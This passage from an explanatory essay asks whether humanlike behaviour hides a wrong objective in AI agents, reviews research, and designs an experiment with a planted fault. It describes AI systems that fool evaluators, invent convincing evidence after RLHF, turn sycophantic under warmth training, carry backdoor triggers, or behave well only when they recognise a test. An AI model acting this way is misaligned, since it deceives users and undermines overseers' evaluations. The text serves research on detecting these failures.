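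DeepMind (2020) later described the agent as having learned to fool its evaluator, though the agent did not need to plan any deception. The evaluator chose clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, and hovering in front of the camera was presumably easier than grasping. The method also closely resembles a forced-choice human-likeness test. If developers used the judges' choices in such a test as a reward, they might get a hand that looks human only from the judges' camera angle.

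### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Visual aids like white lines won't help people check an argument or a computer program. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on human judgements or on a program that imitates them. The training is meant to improve answers, but if the program shares people's weaknesses, it can reward answers that only seem better.

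The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The question-answering model had two versions, one that learned from judgements of similar arguments and one from people's general preferences between chatbot replies. Evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training.

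| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after the training, although the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The final error rate in the first row is worse than guessing, since each question had only two possible answers. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

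Before training, arguments for wrong answers sometimes switched from defending one choice to defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, the arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. The training had removed signs of error without correcting the errors. Training for human-likeness could similarly remove the strange movements that might otherwise warn people about a bad objective.

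The programs fit this comparison less well, because they became more convincing partly by being harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on a few tests of their own, which even faulty programs often passed. So an agent can mislead people by being unfamiliar as well as familiar.

The problem came from the reward, not from training itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct outputs instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The models were small, though, and evaluators with more time might have done better. The reward for programs also only imitated human feedback. It depended solely on whether a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, a measure the researchers chose to mimic how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

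Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs by examining the model's internal activity. A similar method had scored 99.3% at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it (guessing would score 50%). On Wen and colleagues' model, this approach did little better than guessing. A fault planted for an experiment may therefore be easier to detect than one that ordinary training produces.

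### Friendlier answers and more mistakes

Developers who want a chatbot to seem human often make it warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects what a chatbot tells people. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, which includes signalling that it is trustworthy, so training a model to be warm partly means training it to seem trustworthy.

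They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the originals on questions that have clear answers. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm ones had higher error rates on all four tasks:

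| Task | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points after controlling for differences between models and tasks. The paper's abstract reports rises of 10 to 30 points, which presumably come from particular models or harder versions of the questions. The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when users said they were sad.

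As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so retraining alone didn't cause the damage. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too. Simply instructing a model to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

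This complicates the idea that style and objective are separable. With MAQ, developers can combine human movements with any reward without changing the reward. In a language model, however, changing the style seems to have changed the substance as well. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this may be because kindness and honesty often conflict in human conversations. A model that learns to sound kind may also learn to avoid contradicting someone who is upset.

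The evidence is mixed on whether the warm models acquired a different objective or just got worse. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their extra mistakes were most common where the right answer would have disappointed or contradicted the user. That pattern looks more like CoinRun, where the agent kept its skills but its goal changed, than like a loss of knowledge. But the warm models also made more mistakes on plain trivia questions where the user expressed no false belief or sadness, and an objective of pleasing users doesn't explain those very well.

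Ibrahim and colleagues had people rate how warm the answers were, but they didn't measure whether users trusted the warm models more. Even if trust doesn't rise, it can become poorly calibrated when a model becomes less accurate. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, a friendlier manner barely changed people's trust in a chatbot. If that manner had come from warmth training and made the chatbot less accurate, the same level of trust would have been too high.

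### Good behaviour during tests

The warm models' normal scores on standard tests illustrate how a model can behave differently in a test and in use. The reason may simply be that a mathematics problem gives a model little opportunity to be warm, so the test doesn't show how warmth affects its advice. More worryingly, the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

Models can learn to behave well in some circumstances and badly in others. Wen and colleagues describe a model, built by Hubinger and others in 2024, that writes flawed code when a particular trigger appears in its instructions. The researchers trained this behaviour in deliberately, so the model doesn't show that it arises by itself. If a model instead wrote flawed code except when it saw a sign of being tested, its examiners would get good code and everyone else would get flawed code.

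Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is sound if an unsound model can recognise the test and behave well for it. If a sound model always passes and an unsound one passes only when it recognises the test, which happens 80% of the time, one pass should raise an observer's confidence that the model is sound from 0.90 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.08), or about 0.92. Ten passes should raise it to almost 0.99 if the model's chance of recognising each test is independent of the others. But if all ten tests share the same giveaway, such as an unrealistically tidy set of files, a model that recognises one will recognise them all, so confidence should stay at 0.92 after the other nine passes.

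Humanlike behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that had learned to be careful only at certain times could still be careful in a very human way. People who watch it only in a demonstration are in the same position as someone who has seen the CoinRun agent only on its training levels. They would learn more from tests that resemble real use and from checks on what the agent does afterwards.

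### How often people notice a compromised assistant

An agent's user may be the only person able to notice that it is working towards the wrong goal. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how often people notice when an outsider has secretly turned an AI assistant against them. This isn't quite the same as misalignment from training, but the user faces a similar problem because in both cases the assistant appears to be doing its job.

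Few of the 303 participants noticed, and only 2.7% correctly identified what had happened. People reported something unusual or questionable, or said they were unsure, in 8.6% of cases with an ordinary safety notice at the start, 20% with a warning that stayed visible, and 25% with an interactive warning. Before starting, about three quarters had said they were confident they could recognise problems with AI.

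Knowing that a task was dangerous didn't help much either. Participants rated a medical task as the most serious of the nine, but they noticed the problem there only 7.3% of the time. Technical expertise gave people no obvious protection. With the ordinary notice, IT professionals noticed problems 6.8% of the time and other participants 9.6%. Li and colleagues argue from this that expertise makes people more vulnerable, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

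Some participants in Li and colleagues' study said they had concentrated on finishing the task, and one had checked the first few results and trusted the rest. This is sensible with a reliable assistant, but it is unlikely to reveal whether the assistant is serving somebody else. The study didn't compare more and less humanlike assistants, so its results can't show whether a humanlike manner makes people less watchful.

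### When human limits help

There is also a good case that humanlike behaviour makes a wrong objective less harmful or easier to see. Limiting an agent to human movements rules out any exploit that needs an inhuman one. A judge in the study by Guo and colleagues thought that the backhanded hand was "glitching its hand through the door handle". If it really was passing through the handle, it was exploiting a flaw in the simulator and would fail at a real door. No person can pass a hand through solid metal, so a simulated hand that moves only in ways learned from people is unlikely to do so.

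Human movements can also make up for things that the developer forgot to include in the reward. The reward for opening a door may not penalize damaging the handle, but people usually avoid damaging handles, so recordings of their movements reflect some of that care. On the hammer task, the humanlike hand didn't use the violent single blow that the other hand had learned. It also succeeded much less often, so this protection can reduce performance.

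Restricting an agent to humanlike behaviour doesn't protect against exploits that a person could carry out. Wen and colleagues list a well-known example from 2016, in which an agent steering a boat in a video game collected points by circling and repeatedly hitting the same target. A person with a game controller could do the same, so restricting the agent to human steering wouldn't prevent it. A person could also easily hold a hand in front of a camera. Using segments from recordings of real grasping might make that trick harder, because the fingers would tend to close near the object, but the trick requires no inhuman movement.

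Familiar behaviour might also make departures from it easier to notice. A person who has watched a hand grip fifty handles will probably notice if it starts pushing one with its wrist. The backhanded hand looks odd from the beginning, so another oddity may not concern them. In Li and colleagues' study, participants who thought the assistant's output was inconsistent with their expectations noticed the problem 24.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the rest. This is some evidence that expectations matter, but people who had noticed a problem would naturally call the output inconsistent, so it isn't clear which came first. Expectations about an assistant's output also aren't the same as familiarity with a humanlike style.

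This is of limited help with an agent trained by MAQ, because the method suppresses odd movements whether or not the objective is sound. The robot in the care home would never push a handle with its wrist, so observers would have to notice that it was at the wrong door. To do that, they would need to know what it is supposed to do and be there when it does something else.

None of the experiments described here directly tested either side of this argument. The grasping hand and the misleading answers show that an agent can win people's approval without doing what they want, but the researchers didn't vary how humanlike the agent was. Ibrahim and colleagues changed a model's manner and measured its mistakes, but not whether users would notice them. The remarks about the backhanded hand come from people judging the human-likeness of an agent with the right reward. A direct test would give a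 humanlike agent and a mechanical one the same planted fault and compare how many people notice it in each.

Whether humanlike behaviour can hide a wrong objective probably depends on how much of the agent's behaviour has to be humanlike. A nine-step movement can serve almost any purpose, so it is very weak evidence about the objective. A whole afternoon of humanlike behaviour would be harder to combine with a bad objective, because people also choose which doors to open, stop when someone objects, and leave the medicine cupboard alone. In terms of the earlier calculation, an agent with an unsound objective is less likely to match human behaviour over a longer period. That holds only if sound and unsound objectives would lead to different actions at some point in the afternoon, and if the agent doesn't behave differently when someone is watching.

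## Designing the full experiment

An experimenter could use the two door-opening hands to test how humanlike behaviour affects people's trust and their response to a hidden fault. The experiment could run online with recordings of simulated doors, and participants would bet money on what the hand does.

### Two grips and one hidden fault

Suppose each simulated door has a light above it, and the hand's job is to open doors with a green light and leave doors with a red light shut. Ordinary training wouldn't teach either hand to do this, because the reward doesn't depend on the light. Both hands would try to open every door, which is the planted fault. To make a version of each hand without the fault, the experimenter adds a rule that keeps it still whenever the light is red.

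Combining two grips with two versions gives four groups, an arrangement called a factorial design. A computer assigns each participant to one group at random:

| | Sound version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Gripping hand | Leaves red-lit doors shut | Opens red-lit doors |
| Backhanded hand | Leaves red-lit doors shut | Opens red-lit doors |

The sound and faulty versions of a hand are the same trained agent, so they move identically at a green-lit door. Training could also produce the fault by accident, much as it produced the habit of running past the coin in CoinRun.

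If participants saw only green-lit doors, the sound and faulty groups would have the same experience, and any difference in their trust would be due to chance. The fault therefore has to appear at some point, and participants need to make decisions before and after it does.

### What participants do

1. Participants watch 12 recordings of one hand at ordinary doors with a green light. The hand opens 11 of them and fails once.
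2. In the blind round, they see still pictures of 12 new doors. Four are ordinary doors with a green light, four have a green light and a spring too heavy for either hand, and four are ordinary doors with a red light. For each door, participants predict whether the hand will open it, try and fail, or leave it alone. They then keep £2 or bet it on the hand doing its job. A winning bet pays £4, and nobody learns the result yet.
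3. Participants answer the short trust questionnaire.
4. In the feedback round, they make the same decisions about 12 more doors, with the same mix, and watch what the hand does after each decision. A faulty hand now opens doors with a red light.

At the end, the computer picks one of the 24 bets at random and pays only that one, so participants have no reason to spread their risk across several doors. A bet is worth making when the chance of success is above one half. Most people will presumably bet on the ordinary green-lit doors, so their choices about the heavy and red-lit doors will be more informative.

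In the blind round, participants have no evidence of what the hand does at a red light. If they bet on the gripping hand more often at these doors, they have probably inferred from its familiar movement that it also has the right objective. The feedback round measures how quickly they stop betting on it once they see that its objective is wrong.

The feedback round could also include a button for flagging questionable moves, as in the Hanabi experiment by Siu and colleagues. The researchers deliberately gave no examples of such moves and told participants that pressing the button wouldn't change the partner's behaviour. The button would help distinguish people who noticed the fault but kept betting from those who never noticed it.

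### Making the comparison fair

To match the hands on speed, the experimenter can retrain the backhanded one with a small penalty for moving fast, then pair its recordings with gripping-hand recordings of similar length. Pairing without retraining would leave only the slowest backhanded attempts and the quickest gripping ones, which may look odd. Changing the playback speed would be worse, since it could make natural movements look unnatural.

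Both hands must also succeed at the same new doors and fail at the same new doors. In a simulator, the experimenter can make the door springs stiffer until each hand fails in at least 95% of attempts.

Every participant should read the same description, such as "A computer program controls this hand, and it doesn't always do its job." Participants should not be told a name for the hand, how it was trained, or that others are watching a different one. Guo and colleagues told their judges that at least one of the two clips showed a human. That was fine for a test of human-likeness but would confuse a test of trust. Participants should also pass a short quiz about the lights, because anyone who thinks a red-lit door should open will mistake the fault for a success.

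Each participant should see several recordings of one trained copy of a hand. Copies trained by the same method can learn slightly different techniques, so a participant who saw a mixture might think the hand was inconsistent. Different participants should see different copies, though, because the claim is about a way of behaving, not one particular program. Guo and colleagues trained three copies of each agent, which is probably too few for an experiment on trust.

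### The manipulation check and the main measure

The manipulation check should use a separate sample of people, who each watch 12 recordings of one hand and rate how humanlike, smooth, careful and eerie it seems. Asking the betting participants about human-likeness before they bet could prompt them to think about it. Asking them afterwards is less harmful, but by then some will have watched the hand open the wrong doors, which could affect their ratings.

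The main measure of trust is the number of bets in the blind round, from 0 to 12, before the fault has affected anyone's opinion. The experimenter has to choose this measure in advance, because the questionnaire and the later bets offer further chances of a significant result. With six independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

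### Preregistration and debriefing

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan should cover the main measure, the sample size, the statistical models, the rules for excluding participants, and the smallest effect that would matter. The experimenter should also check that the registry has stored the plan.

Excluding participants can bias the result. In their chatbot experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues removed 1,212 people, mostly for failing attention checks, to reach 2,400 usable participants. If one hand is duller to watch, checks after the recordings will remove more people from its group, and the remaining groups will no longer be comparable. Putting the quiz and the attention checks before the first recording avoids this.

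Debriefing begins with an open question about what participants noticed and what they think the study was about. The experimenter then explains the fault, the other three groups and the reason for keeping them secret, and offers to delete the person's data. People who had a faulty hand will usually earn less, so they should receive a bonus equal to the average difference. The experimenter should also tell them that most faults of this kind are hard to predict from ordinary episodes, so that they don't leave feeling foolish.

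### How many participants the experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. To have 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, a comparison between two equal groups needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people per group, where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations. The sum in brackets is about 2.8. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains the same rule in words: the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors away from zero. For $d$ = 0.2, the formula gives 393 people per group, and for $d$ = 0.5 it gives 63.

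The smaller number suits the manipulation check, because the hands should differ clearly in human-likeness. If they differ by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived human-likeness raises trust by 0.4, the effect on trust is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the experiment needs 393 people per group. If they differ by only 0.32, as the chatbots did in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, the effect falls to 0.13 and the experiment needs about 960 per group. Improving the hands may be cheaper than recruiting more people.

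If trust in the two hands doesn't differ significantly, the experimenter needs an equivalence test before concluding that the grip makes no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. He recommends two one-sided tests, one to reject effects below $-\Delta$ and the other to reject effects above $\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest effect that matters. If the true difference is zero, the sample size per group is

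$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.95}+z_{0.90})^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 429$$

Each test uses a 5% level. The second value is $z_{0.90}$ instead of $z_{0.80}$ because the experiment can miss equivalence on either side, so each test can have only a 10% chance of failing. With 429 people per group, an experimenter could detect a difference of 0.2 or, if there is no difference, show that any effect is smaller than that. Narrower limits require more people, and for 0.1 Lakens gives 1,713 per group.

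If the number of bets has a standard deviation of 2.5, a limit of 0.2 equals half a bet out of 12. A developer might not redesign a robot for that, but could care a great deal if the extra bets are all on red-lit doors. When neither theory nor practice suggests a limit, Lakens recommends the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. This makes the study's resource constraints explicit, but it doesn't show that a smaller effect would be unimportant.

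The hardest effect to detect is the interaction, which here means that the grip changes how people respond to the fault. For each participant, let $y$ be the fall in the number of bets on red-lit doors from the blind round to the feedback round. The interaction compares the gripping and backhanded hands (G and B) in their faulty and sound versions (F and S):

$$I = (\bar y_{GF}-\bar y_{BF})-(\bar y_{GS}-\bar y_{BS})$$

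This estimate combines four averages, each with its own error, so its variance is $4\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of people in each of the four groups. The required size is

$$n = \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 785$$

per group, or 3,140 people altogether. If about a third of recruits fail the checks, as they did in the chatbot experiment, the experimenter must recruit about 4,730.

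Even this may be too few. The statistics post assumes that an interaction is typically half as large as the main effect. Detecting the interaction then takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for the interaction, and statistically significant estimates of the interaction are on average more than three times too large. According to *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (2023), the median power to detect a typical interaction was 18% in 159 published psychology studies.

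If the grip is tested separately with faulty hands and working hands, and the effect is significant in only one case, that isn't evidence of an interaction, as Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out. The two effects could be 0.21 and 0.19, with only one of them reaching statistical significance. Concluding from such results that the fault made the difference is a common mistake.

The large sample does help with the main question. In the blind round, the sound and faulty groups have seen the same behaviour, so the experimenter can combine them and compare 1,570 people per hand, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.1 in trust. A team that can afford only about 860 people should drop the fault and the feedback round and test the effect of the grip on trust properly.

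### Why many participants can't replace many recordings

The calculations so far account only for chance variation between people, but some copies of a hand will also seem more trustworthy than others. Wolsiefer explains that if an analysis ignores differences between the items participants see, its results apply only to those items.

If $k$ copies of each hand are divided among $n$ participants per hand, the variance of the difference in trust is roughly

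$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{2\sigma_p^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_c^2}{k}$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between people and $\sigma_c^2$ the variance between copies. Recruiting more people shrinks only the first term. Suppose $\sigma_p^2$ is 1 and $\sigma_c^2$ is 0.05, so copies differ far less than people do. With 1,570 people per hand, the approximate power to detect a difference of 0.2 is:

| Copies of each hand | Power | False positives if the analysis ignores copies |
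|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 71% |
| 10 | 47% | 51% |
| 30 | 84% | 30% |

With three copies, an analysis that ignored the variation between them would find a significant effect in most experiments even if the grip made no difference on average. By chance, one hand would usually have the more appealing copies, and with so many participants even a small difference of this kind would be significant. The same calculation applies to individual recordings, so showing everyone the same clip would be even worse.

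Training 30 copies of each hand is feasible. Guo and colleagues report training times of about eight hours per copy on one graphics card for the ordinary method and one hour for MAQ. All 60 copies would take roughly 270 hours on one card, or under three days on a machine with four cards like theirs.

A mixed model takes these sources of variation into account. It estimates the average effect of the grip together with how much people, doors and copies vary around it. For decisions to bet in the feedback round, the model could be

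$$\Phi^{-1}[P(\text{bet})] = b_0+b_1S+b_2H+b_3SH+u_{\text{person}}+v_{\text{door}}+w_{\text{copy}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the function called $z$ in signal detection. $S$ is +½ if the hand will work at that door and −½ if it won't, and $H$ is +½ for the gripping hand and −½ for the backhanded one. The last three terms let the general level of betting vary by person, door and copy. They also account for the dependence among one person's 12 decisions. If participants in the manipulation check rate each recording separately, the model for that check also needs a term for the recording.

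With this coding, $b_1$ is the average $d'$ (how well people distinguish the doors where the hand will do its job from the others), and $b_3$ is the difference in $d'$ between the hands. The experimenter can therefore test trust and calibration in the same model. A fuller version would also let each effect vary between people and between copies.

### A hypothetical result

Imagine that participants with faulty hands bet as follows in the feedback round:

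| | Gripping hand | Backhanded hand |
|---|---|---|
| Bets when the hand will succeed | 85% | 70% |
| Bets when the hand will fail | 70% | 40% |
| $d'$ | 1.036 − 0.524 = 0.51 | 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.78 |
| Criterion $c$ | −0.78 | −0.14 |

People relied more on the gripping hand at every kind of door, so trust rose. But they were worse at distinguishing successes from failures when they bet, so calibration fell. An experimenter who had only counted bets, or only tested doors that the hands could open, would have reported that humanlike behaviour worked.

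Whether these participants are worse off depends on how often the hand fails. A faulty hand works at only a third of the doors in this round. Compared with never betting, people with the gripping hand lose an average of 37p per door and people with the backhanded hand lose 7p. If the hand worked at 90% of doors and people bet at the same rates, the gripping-hand group would gain £1.39 per door and the backhanded-hand group £1.18, because betting more readily earns more when failures are rare. The two groups would have the same average result if the hand worked at two thirds of doors.

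These calculations assume that a failure does as much harm as a success does good. At 90% success, the gripping hand's advantage disappears once a failure does 4.5 times that much harm, and opening the medicine cupboard in a care home could easily do more. The experimenter should report how the outcome changes with both the failure rate and the harm each failure does, since $d'$ alone doesn't determine whether people benefit.

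Another reason for caution is that calculating $d'$ from a group's average rates makes it too low when some people bet at nearly every door and others at hardly any. If the gripping hand made people differ more in how often they bet, its $d'$ could be lower even though each person judged the doors equally well. The mixed model largely avoids this because it estimates each person's level of betting separately.

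### What each result would mean

The experimenter should write down the interpretation of each result before seeing the data. In this table, "trust" means bets in the blind round and "calibration" means $d'$ in the feedback round:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Judges see little difference in human-likeness | The experiment can't test the claim, and the hands need more work |
| More trust in the gripping hand, calibration equal or better | Good evidence for the claim, and the extra trust did not make people's judgement worse |
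| More trust in the gripping hand, worse calibration | The grip persuades people without helping them judge the hand |
| Trust equivalent within 0.2, better calibration | The grip is useful for judging the hand, though it doesn't raise trust overall |
| Trust equivalent within 0.2, calibration also equivalent | The grip makes no difference large enough to matter in this task |
| Trust significantly different but still within 0.2 | The effect is real but smaller than the experimenter considered important |
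| Trust neither significantly different nor equivalent | The experiment is inconclusive and needs more people or more copies |
| Less trust in the gripping hand | The claim fails here, and ratings of eeriness and carefulness may suggest why |
| After the fault appears, bets fall less for the gripping hand | Familiar behaviour makes people slower to react to a wrong objective |
| After the fault appears, bets fall more for the gripping hand | Familiar behaviour makes a wrong objective easier to notice, or more disappointing |

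Several rows can apply at once. For example, the grip could raise trust in the blind round and also make people react faster to the fault, which would be the best outcome for a defender of humanlike behaviour. Calling results "equivalent" requires an equivalence test for calibration as well as trust, with limits chosen in advance.

### Why mediation analysis isn't enough

If people trust the gripping hand more, the reason may be that it seems human. Researchers often try to test this kind of explanation with mediation analysis. They estimate the effect of the grip on perceived human-likeness ($a$), then the relationship between perceived human-likeness and trust among people who saw the same grip ($b$), and multiply the two. The product, $ab$, is supposed to be the part of the grip's effect on trust that passes through perceived human-likeness.

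Random assignment makes $a$ a causal effect, but it does nothing for $b$, because nobody randomised how human each participant found the hand. Suppose that the grip makes the hand look 0.5 standard deviations more careful, and that carefulness raises both perceived human-likeness and trust, with a strength of 0.6 in each case. Perceived human-likeness itself has no effect on trust at all. The analysis would still find

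$$a = 0.5\times0.6 = 0.30 \qquad b = 0.6\times0.6 = 0.36 \qquad ab \approx 0.11$$

The total effect of the grip on trust is also 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The researcher would conclude that perceived human-likeness explains 36% of the effect, when the true figure is zero. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Measuring carefulness and including it in the model would solve this problem if the measurement were perfect. A noisy rating would remove only part of the error, and the researcher might not think of every quality that matters. Asking about human-likeness before trust doesn't help either, because someone may form both opinions while watching the recordings.

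It would be better to vary carefulness and human-likeness separately. The experimenter could build one hand that gently presses the handle with its back, which looks careful but not human, and another that grips the handle and yanks it. If people trust the gentle backhanded hand as much as the gentle gripping one, carefulness is the more likely explanation. If they trust both gripping hands more than equally careful backhanded ones, human-likeness becomes more plausible. Even then, the grip might have changed something else, such as how easily people can predict the hand, so the experimenter could also compare their predictions in the blind round.

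### Adapting the experiment to chatbots

For a chatbot, the job could be to recommend a hotel. The experimenter writes a set of requests, each with one hotel that clearly fits best. Both the sound chatbot and the faulty one recommend that hotel, except that the faulty one doesn't when another hotel on the list pays a commission. Participants first see requests where no other hotel pays a commission, then bet on whether the chatbot will choose well for new customers.

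The humanlike and mechanical versions must give the same advice. The safest method is to have one program choose the hotel and the reasons for it, and a second program put them into words. Retraining a model to sound human could change its accuracy, as happened in the experiments with warm models. Separate judges should check that both versions contain the same facts and seem equally kind. All participants should know that they are talking to an AI, unless the experimenter also wants to study the effect of telling them.

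Live conversations all differ, unlike repeated recordings, but they still test only one humanlike chatbot if they all come from one language model with one set of instructions. Several people should independently write instructions for each version of the chatbot, preferably for more than one language model. The mixed-effects model used in the analysis should include terms for the instructions and the hotel request.

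If a chatbot experiment had as many people per version as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had, it would have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two versions. For the same power, an interaction would have to be at least 0.23 standard deviations.

### Adapting it to long use

People could use the hand or chatbot every day for several weeks and decide each time whether to rely on it. The fault might first appear in the fourth week, after they have had time to form habits. The main measure would be how many times they rely on the agent in faulty cases before they stop. Some people won't stop before the study ends, so the analysis has to treat their totals as minimums instead of leaving them out.

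Daily decisions give a more precise estimate of each person's average reliance. If two weekly scores from the same person correlate at 0.5, the average of eight scores has 56% of the variance of a single one. The number of people needed to detect a difference of 0.2 falls from 393 to 221 per group. This reduction applies to average reliance over the whole period, but detecting a change after the fault appears could still take many more people.

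A small initial difference in trust could last for weeks if people who don't rely on the agent never see it work. To test this, the experimenter could show half the participants every outcome and the other half only the outcomes of attempts they had delegated. If the trust gap between the grips closes only among participants who see every outcome, lack of experience with the agent was sustaining it.

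People who dislike an agent are more likely to leave the study, so the remaining users would look more trusting than the original group. The experimenter should pay participants for answering each week whether or not they use the agent, and count a refusal to use it as a decision not to rely on it.
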